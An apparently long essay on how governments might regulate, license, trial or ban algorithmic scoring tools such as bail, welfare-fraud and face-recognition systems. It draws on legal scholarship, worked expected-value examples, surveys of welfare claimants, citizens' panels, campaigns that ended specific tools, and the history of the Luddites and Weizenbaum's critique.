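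Critics can also face a burden of proof they cannot meet. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examines a proposal to delay regulation until certain milestones are met, such as a taxonomy of AI's risks. It finds the milestones "unworkably vague" and argues that existing research may already meet them. When no evidence can satisfy a standard, a tool is in effect banned if developers have to meet that standard and permitted indefinitely if critics do.

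### What risk regulation takes for granted

Most laws on automated decisions require developers or users to assess and reduce a system's risks, and allow the remaining risks in return for its benefits. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, argues that this approach, called risk regulation, "typically assumes a technology will be adopted". Kaminski calls it "techno-correctionist", a term from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin, meaning that it tries to fix a technology so that people can use it, and seldom addresses whether they should.

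Suppose a city has to write an impact assessment for a welfare-fraud score. Officials list each risk and what they will do about it. They can record that they have removed age from the inputs, but the form has no obvious place to say that the city should instead spend the money finding people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

Kaminski also warns that risk regulation gives priority to harms that officials can count and can make policy choices look technical. Food regulators once settled on a factor of 100 to convert the results of animal experiments into safe doses for people. The factor reflected a judgement about how much caution to apply, although it looked scientific. Allegheny County's leaders made a similar judgement when they set the "high-risk" threshold at 18.

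Kaminski still does not reject risk regulation, which "may be a good-enough fit" in many ways. Some risk regulation starts from a ban, as when American law forbids a new medicine or nuclear reactor until a regulator considers it safe enough. Regulators can therefore measure risks without assuming that a technology will go ahead, provided that the law forbids it until someone shows that it is safe enough.

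### Courses between a fix and a ban

| Course | Who must prove what | Nearest real case |
|---|---|---|
| Use until someone shows harm | Critics must show that the tool does damage | The health-care score that predicted cost |
| Licence | The developer or user must meet set standards before use | Live face recognition by EU police, who normally need a judge's or independent authority's approval |
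| Approval on the model of medicines | The developer must show that the tool is safe and works for a stated purpose | American approval of medical devices that contain AI |
| Moratorium | Nobody, if it ends on a date; whoever wants the tool, if it ends on a condition | California's pause on face recognition in police body cameras; Santa Cruz's ban on predictive policing |
| Trial with a stopping rule | The agency must show that results stay within limits it set beforehand | Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot, in part |
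| Planned withdrawal | The agency must show, before each renewal, that the tool still works | No well-known case among scoring tools |

**Licences.** Pasquale's earlier LPE Project essay raised the possibility of licensing face recognition only for "socially productive uses". *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) extends the idea to high-risk systems in general. Such a system would be unlawful until its provider had shown that it was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable.

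This scheme differs from an ordinary audit because it requires a system to be appropriate, so even an accurate system can fail. For example, researchers studied months of mouse movements by people who later searched Bing for information about Parkinson's disease, and software detected tremors too slight for a person to notice. Malgieri and Pasquale would license doctors to use such a finding for early diagnosis, but refuse a license to a company that wanted to use it to discriminate against people who might be ill. They might allow face recognition to search for terrorists but not to catch speeding drivers or benefit cheats.

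Malgieri and Pasquale would begin by licensing the largest companies, perhaps those whose systems affect more than a million people, although they concede that a start-up's software for scoring students could be just as dangerous. Licence fees could help fund the regulator. In the United States, companies would probably object that licensing restricts their freedom of speech, an argument RealPage has made against New York's rent-software law. Malgieri and Pasquale reply that cities already require permits for parades, which are also a form of expression.

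Europe's AI Act contains a weaker version of the idea. It requires providers of high-risk systems to assess them before putting them on the market. Malgieri and Pasquale called the European Commission's 2021 draft "timid", partly because it covered a fixed list of uses and did not require providers to publish their justification. The EU has since postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems.

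*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposes an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States. The agency would approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms only after evidence showed that they were safe and effective for their intended use. It could also attach conditions, such as limiting a self-driving system to highways, and penalise any other use.

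Tutt's main argument is historical. In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison, without testing the mixture for toxicity. More than 100 people died, most of them children. The next year Congress gave the FDA the power to review new drugs before sale. In 1960 another company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. The FDA delayed approval for a year, apparently because the company's claims did not match even cursory animal tests, and during the delay evidence emerged that the drug caused severe birth defects. Thalidomide disabled thousands of children worldwide but only a handful in the United States. The FDA could keep the drug off the market without knowing about the birth defects because the law required the company to show that the drug was safe.

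A similar rule for software could produce evidence that nobody has reason to collect now. AI Now Institute (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's point that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) reports that drug and device developers must pass several "approval gates" and afterwards report failures to a central registry.

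The result would depend largely on what the developer had to show. The Public Safety Assessment might pass a test of safety alone, but it would have had difficulty passing a test of effectiveness in Dane County, where it did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The health-care score would have passed easily if its stated purpose had been to predict cost. Unlike a pill, software has error rates that change with the local population and the threshold, so approval in one county would be weak evidence for approving it in another.

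Slow approval can lead to deaths. The FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites estimates that delays to such drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. The comparison with drugs is fair for software that might detect heart attacks, but delaying a bail score that hardly changes anything would do little harm.

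Approval can also be too easy. The FDA has approved more than 1,200 medical devices that contain AI, about 96 percent of them because the maker showed substantial equivalence to an existing device. Makers can do this without running a new clinical trial, so "approved" may mean much less for software than for a new drug.

California's moratorium on face recognition in police body cameras expired after three years, regardless of what anyone had learned by then. Santa Cruz's ban instead lasts until the council accepts the evidence for a tool, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the software. But if a ban like this requires evidence from real use, it may stop researchers from gathering that evidence unless the law exempts experiments.

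A pause can also harm the people it is meant to protect. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) models an agency that can help people now or observe them for longer to predict their needs better. Suppose a tenant has a 50 percent chance of eviction each month, and a housing voucher removes the risk completely. A voucher on the first day prevents an 87.5 percent chance (1 − 0.5³) of eviction over three months. If the city watches for two months first, three quarters of such tenants will already have lost their homes. Those who remain may also be harder to rank, because the people at highest risk, who were the easiest to identify, have gone. The model is about waiting for data on people, not for evidence about a tool, but postponing a useful tool also leaves people without help they need now.

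A trial can have a stopping rule, which is a result, fixed in advance, that ends the trial. Amsterdam came close to this by requiring that Smart Check not discriminate. The rule worked even though the evidence was inconclusive, because the city had put the burden of proof on the tool. Unlike Dane County's randomised trial, however, the pilot probably lacked a proper comparison with human decisions.

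A better trial would have both a stopping rule and such a comparison, as well as a plan made beforehand for unclear results, which are common in small pilots. It could begin, as Amsterdam's first test did, without consequences for the applicants.

Permission to use a tool could also expire unless the agency makes its case again. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends periodic review as part of the default approach to new technologies. Kaminski finds that AI laws make too little use of kill switches, thresholds for shutting a system down, and licences that lapse when a user breaks the conditions. San Francisco's Proposition E lets the police try a surveillance technology for a year before they have to submit a policy for it, but a policy is not evidence that the technology works.

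A tool is harder to withdraw once people rely on it. In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika and then ChatGPT, and Malgieri and Pasquale report that many users suffered emotional distress. They think the authority was right to act, but that with a check before release it would not have had to choose between two harms. People flagged by a fraud score are unlikely to miss it, but an agency that had dismissed its caseworkers might be unable to manage without it. A credible plan would therefore keep enough trained staff to take over the work again.

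### When does a trial beat a ban?

In an invented example, a city is considering a scoring tool that has a 70 percent chance of being sound. The tool would bring a net gain of 10 units a year if sound and a net loss of 30 if unsound. Using it immediately has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 units a year. A ban has a value of 0, so if the city had no way to learn more, it should ban the tool even though it is probably sound.

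Suppose a short trial would show whether the tool is sound. The city keeps a sound tool, which contributes 0.7 × 10 = 7. It ought to withdraw an unsound one, but officials may have grown attached to it or signed a long contract. Let *q* be the chance that an unsound tool stays in use. The expected loss is then 0.3 × 30 × *q* = 9*q*, so the trial is worth about 7 − 9*q* a year, leaving aside its cost. It is better than a ban unless *q* exceeds 7/9, or about 0.78. If an unsound tool causes a loss of 100 a year instead of 30, the trial is worth 7 − 30*q*, and the limit falls to about 0.23.

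| Course | Value per year if an unsound tool costs 30 | Value per year if it costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate use | −2 | −23 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |
| Trial, and the city always withdraws an unsound tool (*q* = 0) | 7 | 7 |
| Trial, and it does so half the time (*q* = 0.5) | 2.5 | −8 |
| Trial, and it never does so (*q* = 1) | −2 | −23 |

The choice between a trial and a ban therefore depends on how much harm a bad tool would do and on whether the institution withdraws bad tools. Two people can agree about the software and still disagree about the trial because only one of them trusts the city to withdraw a bad tool. Selinger and Hartzog's case against police face recognition amounts to a claim that both the harm and *q* are high. Nobody has measured *q*, and the known cases differ. Amsterdam ended its pilot, while New Orleans went from a ban to live scanning.

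Real trials are also fallible. If the trial misses one unsound tool in five, and the city withdraws only half of those it detects, *q* is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The trial is still worth 1.6 a year when an unsound tool costs 30, but its value falls to −11 when an unsound tool costs 100.

We can use the same figures to estimate how much proof to demand when no trial is possible. Using the tool immediately is better than banning it only if the chance that the tool is sound exceeds 30/(10 + 30), or 75 percent. If the harm is 100 instead of 30, the chance must exceed 100/(10 + 100), or about 91 percent. A law could reasonably demand stronger evidence for a tool used to decide who goes to jail than for one used to place students in college courses.

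All of these sums weigh one person's gain against another's loss. The 10 might be money the city saves, and the 30 might be harm to a few hundred families it wrongly accuses. Kaminski warns that this kind of analysis can dismiss even immense harm to individuals when the collective benefit is large. People who think a court should never jail anyone on a forecast will reject the trial at any value of *q*. Others may accept the method but dispute the 30, and a parent who has lived through a false accusation may put it much higher than the official who runs the programme would.

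## Who decides under each approach, experts or the people affected?

When a parent and an official disagree about how harmful a false accusation is, better calculations cannot resolve the disagreement, so someone needs the authority to decide whose estimate to use. In *Odd Numbers*, an essay for Real Life, Frank Pasquale argues that the dispute over reforming or restricting algorithms is about who has this authority. Complaints about a tool will usually lead to more data and less biased software if developers answer to engineers, but if developers answer to the public, people can also ask what limits to put on the tool and whether anyone should build it.

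Pasquale uses the legal scholar Edward Rubin's definition of accountability, under which one actor is accountable to another if the other can demand an explanation and can reward or punish it for its answer or its performance. By that standard, publishing error rates does not by itself make a company accountable to the people it scores, because they may have no way to punish it for a bad result.

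Pasquale describes a meeting on AI ethics where an organiser assured companies that nobody there wanted to slow data collection. Pasquale then mentioned a Chinese school that filmed its pupils' faces and posture and sent teachers daily reports on who had paid attention. Pasquale did not want anyone to collect that data, whatever the benefits. An engineer might make the attention scores more accurate, but has no special authority on whether a school should film children all day.

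### What people need to know to take part

To repair a tool, somebody has to measure the fault, change the software and test it again. In Amsterdam, city staff chose which of several fairness measures to equalise, and only they could run the model on applicants' records. A benefit recipient could complain about an investigation but could not find out how often the model wrongly flagged parents.

Training alone would not have solved this problem, because people also need access to a system to repair it. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that allocates cash assistance in Jordan, where the government refuses to say which indicators of poverty the algorithm uses. A statistician outside the government is hardly better placed to propose a repair than the families who apply.

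People can argue about banning a system without knowing how it works. In February 2026, more than 60 residents of Milwaukee, Wisconsin, came to a meeting of the city's Fire and Police Commission about police use of face recognition, according to *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (Holmes, 2026). Paul Smith, a member of the Oneida Nation, said that there is "no presumption of innocence when you're being watched all the time". Taleavia Cole said that police in a neighbouring city had put her on a list after she protested against the killing of her brother.

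The commission also heard from experts at New York University's Policing Project, who said that face recognition can help investigations but carries serious risks. They thought the whole community should decide whether to use it. TMJ4's *MKE police chief outlines facial recognition limits as residents voice concerns* (2026) reports that the experts recommended strong safeguards for any city that allows the technology, and that every member of the public who spoke opposed it. Less than a day later, the police chief, Jeffrey Norman, announced a ban. His office said the department still believed the technology was useful but considered public trust "far more valuable".

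The police union was "deeply concerned and disappointed". It argued that the ban would shift danger onto residents and officers, and that detectives had used the software only to generate leads.

### Judges, caseworkers and nurses

The union's members belong to a third group that Pasquale's contrast leaves out, the professionals whose judgement a tool replaces or guides. They are neither engineers nor, in this case, the people the tool identifies. Judges, caseworkers, nurses and detectives all have something to gain or lose, and their role depends on how people respond to a harmful tool.

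| Response | Technical experts | Professionals | Affected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical fix | Choose and test the change | Work with the revised score | Can report harm but seldom check the repair |
| Human review | Decide what the reviewer sees | Make the final decision | Depend on the reviewer |
| Shared control of design | Build what the group agrees on | Explain how the work is done | Help decide whether to build the tool at all |
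| Ban | Provide evidence and help define what is forbidden | Get their discretion back | Can campaign for the ban, but then face the officials again |

A ban on a scoring tool usually returns the decision to professionals and gives the affected people no new authority, though it can still benefit them. After British students protested against exam grades assigned by an algorithm, the exam boards replaced those grades with teachers' assessments. Amsterdam's welfare applicants had less to gain from the end of Smart Check, because the caseworkers who resumed making the decisions had biases of their own.

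Whether professionals side with the people they deal with depends on what the tool is for. Johnson and colleagues found that some organisations wanted software because their staff had "too much empathy", which made leasing agents reluctant to raise rents and nurses reluctant to cut patients' hours of care. Nurses in that position are natural allies of their patients. In Missouri, home care nurses helped legal aid groups and outside researchers estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect 1,200 patients, and the state dropped it before it did any harm. Milwaukee's detectives had the opposite interest, because face recognition gave them new power over suspects without reducing their discretion.

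### Campaigns for a ban also need experts

Milwaukee residents drew on research as well as personal experience. Nadiyah Johnson, who runs a local technology organisation, cited federal tests in which false positive rates were as much as 10 to 100 times higher for Black people. Amanda Merkwae of the American Civil Liberties Union had spent five months trying to get police records and had threatened to sue. Her organisation then examined 16 cases that the police had cited in presentations about the technology, and found that the police reports in a handful of them never mentioned it. Defence lawyers who asked how the algorithms worked could not find out because the information was proprietary.

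*Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) describes four ways computer scientists can help people who want more than a repair. They can diagnose a problem by measuring it, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with the error rates of face analysis software. They can force officials to state exactly what a tool should achieve. They can rebut claims about what software can do. And they can draw attention to an old problem by studying the technology involved, as the political scientist Virginia Eubanks did with poverty in *Automating Inequality*. Abebe and colleagues observe that a book about the algorithms that administer poverty policy attracts many readers who would never pick up a book about the policy itself.

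Experts help a campaign for a ban most directly by rebutting claims about what a system can do. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement planned to use an algorithm to predict whether each visa applicant would become a "positively contributing member of society". A group of computing scholars wrote to the agency that "no computational methods can provide reliable or objective assessments" of such traits, and the agency later abandoned the plan. Applicants could have said that the plan was unjust, but if they had said it was technically impossible, an official could have dismissed them more easily than the scholars.

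Mathematical results can rule out a whole class of repairs, as the theorem about base rates did in Amsterdam. But that theorem is a weak argument for a ban, because it limits human officials too.

Abebe and colleagues warn that officials told that a tool fails may simply improve it. The sociologist Kevin Haggerty noticed this in debates over surveillance cameras, where opponents kept pointing out that the cameras did not reduce crime. He wrote that when critics say a surveillance technology does not work, "one wonders if they would be thrilled if ...".

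Legislators also need technical advice to write a ban that does what they intend. San Francisco's ban accidentally outlawed city employees' iPhones, and Virginia replaced its ban with an accuracy standard that mostly measured the wrong kind of error. Residents can decide that police should not scan crowds, but someone has to work out whether the wording also covers searching a recording an hour later.

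### Repair involves public choices too

Pasquale's contrast also exaggerates the role of experts in repair, because many decisions in a technical project require no technical training. Abebe and colleagues point out that developers have to specify goals that officials usually leave vague, which gives the public something definite to argue about.

One of their examples concerns subsidies for households that might fall into financial trouble. A government could try to minimise the number of households that get into trouble, or to protect the household at greatest risk. Suppose there is money for one subsidy and two families need it. The subsidy would cut the first family's chance of getting into trouble from 50 percent to 20 percent, and the second family's from 90 percent to 80 percent.

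| Who gets the subsidy | First family's risk | Second family's risk | Expected number in trouble | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First family | 20% | 90% | 1.1 | 90% |
| Second family | 50% | 80% | 1.3 | 80% |

A developer who minimises the expected number will help the first family, and one who minimises the highest risk will help the second. Abebe and colleagues show that the two goals can rank households in exactly opposite orders. A programmer is good at working out these consequences but has no better claim than anyone else to say which goal is right.

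Designing a bail score involves a similar choice. The law is mainly concerned with defendants who might flee or hurt someone before trial, but many scores predict any missed court date. People often miss court because they have no transport or have confused the time. A member of the public can understand how this differs from fleeing and object to a model that treats the two alike. But once officials have chosen what to predict, they tend to keep predicting it because the data is already available, and the people harmed may never learn that there was a choice.

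### When is participation real?

When the public demands a say, agencies and companies often invite people to help design a tool. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) warns of "participation-washing", using people's involvement to make a project look more democratic than it is. The paper distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice, which *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) summarises with examples. Participation is work when a company trains a model on its users' data without asking or paying them. A single focus group about people's preferences is consultation. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship in which a community helps decide whether and how to build a model.

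The idea resembles Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation", which ranks forms of involvement by how much power they give citizens. Amsterdam's Participation Council could change the model but not stop the project, so its role counts as consultation, which is partway up the ladder.

Participation can improve a product without giving the participants more power. Large American companies widely adopted participatory design for office technology in the 1970s and 1980s, according to *Power to the People?* (2022). They involved the equipment's future users because this raised quality and saved time and money. The participants did not necessarily benefit and were very unlikely to gain influence over the company.

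Commercial incentives make participation as justice difficult. A vendor wants to sell the same score to many counties, but families in each county may want different things from it or not want it at all. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* argues that real participation depends on local circumstances and so conflicts with the industry's wish to sell one product everywhere. A county could reduce the conflict by consulting residents before choosing a vendor, when rejecting the score would still be easy.

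Some agencies do not consult anyone. Johnson and colleagues report that Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for more than a year before the public found out. Students at Carnegie Mellon University, whose researchers are well placed to study such tools, had to file a public records request to learn that nobody had meaningfully consulted the affected communities.

A right to refuse a tool would give the people affected more than an advisory role, but it raises the problem of who should hold that right. Those people may disagree with each other and with the campaigners who speak for them. Amsterdam's council had up to 15 members, and a different group might have accepted Smart Check with an appeals process.

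### Do affected people want bans?

The best evidence on welfare tools comes from *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025), which surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In the first of its three surveys, Americans chose between public servants who took eight weeks to decide a claim and software that was one to six weeks faster but made 5 to 30 percent more false rejections. They answered on a scale from 0 ("definitely a public servant") to 100 ("definitely the AI program").

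On average, people would accept an increase of 2.4 percentage points in false rejections for each week the software saved. Welfare claimants rated the software an average of 5.9 points lower on the scale than other people did. Among British participants, nearly half of whom received a benefit called Universal Credit, the acceptable increase was 5 percentage points per week saved, and claimants again rated the software lower, by 5.7 points. British participants slightly preferred public servants even when the software was exactly as fast and accurate.

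Dong and colleagues asked other participants to guess how the opposite group would answer. People who did not receive benefits overestimated claimants' willingness to use the software, by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 in Britain. The British participants could earn money for accurate guesses, so carelessness probably does not explain the mistake. Knowing a claimant or having once claimed other benefits did not seem to make their guesses more accurate. British claimants guessed the other group's answers almost correctly.

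These errors matter because claimants are a minority. Suppose they make up a fifth of the population and give a tool an average of 34 points, while everyone else gives it 40. The average for the whole population is 38.8, so a government that relied on it would mainly be following people the tool is never used to assess. Officials who tried to correct for this by imagining themselves as claimants would probably still overestimate how many claimants approved.

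In the third survey, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs with different speeds and error rates. Claimants cared about accuracy almost as much as other people did but gave about half as much weight to speed. An agency that promotes its software by promising shorter waits may therefore overestimate how much claimants value speed.

A right of appeal did not reassure people much either. In the British survey, the researchers told some participants that claimants could ask for a human review if the software rejected them unfairly. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes a slight increase in trust, but the study found no statistically significant effect on people's choices. This suggests that an agency cannot win people over just by announcing a right of appeal. It is weak evidence against appeals themselves, because winning one might impress claimants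 more than reading about it in a survey.

A gap of about six points on a scale of 100 is not evidence that claimants want a ban, because the survey measured which kind of decision people preferred, not what they thought the law should forbid. Dong and colleagues conclude that developers should involve vulnerable groups, but Amsterdam's Participation Council would have considered that insufficient.

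People can also see harm in not building a tool. In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked 295 Americans to think of uses for present and future AI, choose one, and describe what would happen if companies developed it and if they did not. Afterward, 83 percent supported developing the use they had chosen and 17 percent opposed it. The harm participants expected from not developing it was the best predictor of support, stronger than the expected benefits or harms of developing it.

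We can learn little from this result about bail or fraud scores. The participants chose the uses and often picked things that might help them, such as medical advice, education and everyday chores. Somebody who wants software to plan meals may still object when a welfare office uses software to investigate him. But Mun and colleagues' method would be useful for scoring tools too, because it makes people consider what they would lose without the tool as well as what they fear from it. When two participants considered software for buying groceries, one rejected it, thinking that people would benefit from having to go out and meet others, while the other supported it despite seeing less dependence on technology as the main benefit of doing without it.

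### What a citizens' panel asked for

A citizens' panel involves fewer people than a survey but gives them time to learn and argue. *The Citizens' Biometrics Council* (Peppin, 2021) describes a British panel of 50 people who spent 60 hours in 2020 on face recognition, fingerprinting and similar technologies. They heard from police strategists, developers, regulators and campaigners. The organisers held separate workshops for people from ethnic minorities, LGBTQI+ people and disabled people, and at least one member of each group joined the main panel.

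The panel's recommendations on biometrics included a new law, an independent regulator that could license uses, and a moratorium on large-scale use until the law was in place. The panel did not ask for a permanent ban. Its members disagreed about policing. Some accepted cameras outside a railway station but objected to cameras on officers' bodies because of the effect on Black people and other ethnic minorities. Peppin presents the recommendations as a range of conclusions because the organisers did not ask the whole panel to agree.

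The organiser, the Ada Lovelace Institute, had called for a moratorium on face recognition in 2019, and its choice of evidence and speakers may have influenced the members. But it also invited police and developers, and hired an outside firm to evaluate the process.

The panel's recommendations on accuracy show where members of the public need technical help. One set a minimum of 99 percent for police, and another said that the technology "needs to be 100% accurate". Requiring 100 percent would amount to a ban, because no system can guarantee it. The 99 percent minimum might permit far more errors than its supporters intended. If a system correctly clears 99 percent of innocent people and police scan 100,000 passengers a day, it will wrongly match about 1,000 of them daily. The members could judge how many wrongful stops were tolerable, but they needed a statistician to turn that number into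 an accuracy standard.

The panel had more than a token effect on official policy. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2023) quotes the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, as saying that the members' views "have helped us in framing what the law expects" of organisations that plan to use biometrics. The regulator still kept the power to decide.

A larger British survey, which Interface describes, also found more support for limits than unlimited use. Fifty-five percent of people wanted the government to restrict police use of face recognition, and 46 percent wanted a right to opt out. Among people from ethnic minorities, for whom the software is less accurate, 56 percent wanted that right. One of Peppin's panel members realised that an opt-out would be hard to combine with police searches, because anyone planning a crime would use it. The survey therefore shows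 that many people want control over the technology, but not whether they would choose a ban or a set of rules if those were the only options police could give them.

### Who actually ends a tool?

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms around the world and found that organisations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms. They divide a campaign into six phases, which can overlap, repeat or not happen at all. One of their cases is RUGS, an algorithm that Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

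| Phase | What happens | Arkansas |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | People learn that the tool exists or does harm | Beneficiaries lost many hours of care |
| Diagnosis | Critics investigate how it works and whom it hurts | Nobody in the state could explain one beneficiary's cuts |
| Dissemination | Critics publicise what they have found | Beneficiaries, lawyers and journalists drew attention to the cuts |
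| Dialogue | The owner responds, sometimes only in court | State officials resisted calls to stop |
| Decision | The owner or an authority keeps, repairs or ends the tool | A state court invalidated the algorithm |
| Death | The owner replaces the tool, and victims may seek redress | The state had to find another way to allocate care |

One beneficiary had written to ask the state to turn the algorithm off and return to human assessment, which took another three years. Arkansas later paid $460,000 to three people who had sued, but hundreds of others whose care it had cut received no compensation. The organisation that developed the algorithm, interRAI, paid nothing.

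The beneficiaries knew from the start, without help from experts, that the cuts were harming them. But their complaints had an effect only when lawyers could turn them into a legal claim. A similar case in Idaho took 2,000 hours of lawyers' time and more than $40,000 for expert advice before the state agreed to settle. Few people who have just lost part of their care can pay for that.

Most of the abandoned tools ended because the organisation that owned or used them chose to stop, often after bad publicity, rather than because of a court or legislature. In Oregon, the Associated Press published a critical article about the state's child-welfare tool, and a US senator immediately contacted the state agency about racial bias. Oregon ended its four-year pilot of the tool two weeks after the article appeared.

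Consumer products were withdrawn faster than tools that governments used on people. Customers usually know they are using a product, and they can post about a bad experience online. People scored by a government agency may not know the score exists. Public pressure is therefore weakest where a tool has the most power over people, unless a law requires the agency to tell them.

The 24 successes out of 40 do not mean that 60 percent of all campaigns succeed. Johnson and colleagues chose cases with enough public documents to reconstruct what happened, which probably favours campaigns that attracted attention. They also counted a tool as abandoned if at least one organisation had stopped using it, even if others still used it.

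The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group in Los Angeles, campaigned to abolish the police department's predictive programmes, including PredPol, rather than improve them. The department dropped PredPol in 2020, but the police chief cited the cost during the pandemic, so it is hard to say how much the campaign contributed. Public records later showed that the company still had contracts with dozens of American cities, many of which had not disclosed them. When the company renamed itself Geolitica, it also changed its slogan from "The Predictive Policing Company" to "Data-Driven Community Policing".

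Development problems and a lack of resources may end more projects than the public record suggests. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, analysed 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI incidents. Ethical concerns contributed to the decision in 81 cases and a lack of resources in only 4. They then surveyed people who build or manage AI systems and collected 17 more cases, 12 abandoned and 5 continued although the respondent thought they should have stopped. Development problems were a factor in 14 of these cases, a lack of resources in 9, organisational priorities in 9, and ethical concerns in only 3.

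Neither set of cases is typical. The database collects incidents that caused harm or controversy, so ethical concerns are bound to be common in it, and 85 percent of its abandoned systems were already in use. The survey is small and includes many tools that do not judge people, such as software for summarising notifications. Still, the difference between the two is so large that campaigns probably explain only some of the abandonments. Managers can drop a project over poor data or an exhausted budget without the public ever hearing about it.

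These studies suggest that Pasquale's two audiences, engineers and the public, both have less power than the people who own or pay for a tool. Engineers can tell a manager that a model does not work, and campaigners can make it embarrassing to keep, but the manager usually decides. If critics show that a fraud score costs more than it saves, a city council may therefore cancel it even without sharing their moral objection.

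An owner who can choose to end a tool can also bring it back. Some of Chappidi and Singh's respondents said their organisations would probably return to abandoned projects when they had more time or staff. Milwaukee's ban on police use of face recognition is a directive from the police chief, and his office said it would last until the department had finished writing a policy. Blake (2026) reports in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* that the police were still not using face recognition in September, although cases involving earlier searches remained in the courts. The Fire and Police Commission, where residents had made their case, has little power to make the ban permanent because state legislators have worked to remove its authority over police policy.

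## Should automation be resisted as a whole?

Milwaukee's ban covers one technology in one police department, and the city can still score its residents in other ways. Some critics think campaigns against single tools will always come too late, and oppose all automated judgement of people. The fullest recent case for this is *Resisting AI* (2022) by Dan McQuillan, a former physicist who has worked for Amnesty International and the British health service. McQuillan writes on the first page that AI will "amplify austerity while enabling authoritarian politics" (quoted in Working Library's *Resisting AI*).

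McQuillan's allies and predecessors disagree about a good deal, but most of what they say fits into one argument:

- The harm comes from sorting people by statistics on a large scale, and from the power this gives to whoever runs the system.
- Repairing a tool, or banning it on its own, leaves that power in place.
- The gains go mainly to those who already have power.
- People can make these decisions in other ways.

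Anyone who accepts all four claims has good reason to stop arguing about individual tools, but some of the claims have much better evidence than others.

### What the Luddites opposed

Pasquale recalls in *Real Life* that an organiser told companies at a meeting, "We're not Luddites here", before assuring them that nobody wanted to slow data collection. Most people use the word for someone who fears or dislikes machines. The original Luddites were English textile workers who began breaking machines in 1811. Noble (1995) argues in *Progress without People* that they objected to lower wages, unemployment, shoddier goods and factory discipline, not to machinery as such. They attacked the machines that employers were using to bring these about.

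Noble's best evidence that machines can serve power as well as efficiency comes from the weavers of Bolton. In 1834 they said the chief advantage of power looms was to put work "under more immediate control and management" and to prevent theft, rather than to reduce costs. The weavers wanted a tax on power looms, and an ally, J. H. Sadler, promoted a pendulum hand-loom that would have preserved their skills and kept them out of the factories.

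Historians disagree about why the workers chose to break machines. Eric Hobsbawm called it a form of collective bargaining by riot, when unions were illegal. Geoffrey Bernstein thinks machine breaking also united workers from different trades and regions who had little else in common. Noble writes that they destroyed over a thousand mills around Nottingham in 1811 and 1812, but other histories report about a thousand knitting frames, which is far more plausible. Roszak, in *In Defense of the Living Earth*, adds that the men were hungry and might have welcomed steam power if anyone had met their grievances.

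So the Luddites' history supports the claim that a machine can shift power from workers to owners, but not the claim that people should resist all machines. Modern writers who took up the name went further. Sale's *Neo-Luddites and Lessons from the Luddites* quotes the psychologist Chellis Glendinning, who wanted "the creation of a new worldview" because she thought eliminating single items such as pesticides or nuclear weapons would not be enough. In *Are Luddites Confused?* (1979), the philosopher Dan Lyons defended a general dislike of technical progress, arguing that people are likely to misuse new technical powers and that the misuse will do more harm than good. Taken at face value, this argument would count against vaccines as much as risk scores, though Lyons aimed only to show that the position deserves a serious hearing.

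Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) contains a more practical idea, "epistemological Luddism". People would temporarily disconnect or dismantle a system they depend on, to find out what it does for them and what they could do without. Dane County's bail trial came close to this, since court staff withheld the score from the judge in half the cases. The judge's decisions were about as good without it.

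### From looms to computers

Joseph Weizenbaum applied a similar suspicion to computers in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), the article that contains his warning about "what the machine says". He complained that people had let technology determine which questions they asked. He contrasted the question a simple man might ask, "Do we need these things?", with technology's question, "what electronic wizardry will make them safe?" Pasquale's second wave of critics made much the same complaint almost fifty years later.

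Weizenbaum also explained how responsibility disappears. Teams of programmers built the big military and government systems of the time over many years, as patchworks of techniques that happened to work. By the time officials relied on a system, most of its programmers had left and nobody understood the whole. Officials then made decisions by rules that no one could state, and hardly dared to change the system in case it stopped working. Weizenbaum's father used to end arguments by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine its author and disagree, which he could not do with these systems. He did not object to Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics, in the same way, because anyone who doubted its answers could argue with the mathematical theory behind them.

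Weizenbaum's 1976 book also lists work that computer scientists should refuse to do. A review reproduced by the blog akito-fujita (2023) quotes him as ruling out tools that attack "life itself" or that substitute for "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". He also ruled out projects with irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee, such as automatic speech recognition. Downes, a Canadian writer on education, finds these tests weak, and Weizenbaum admitted that his judgements had "no moral force except on myself".

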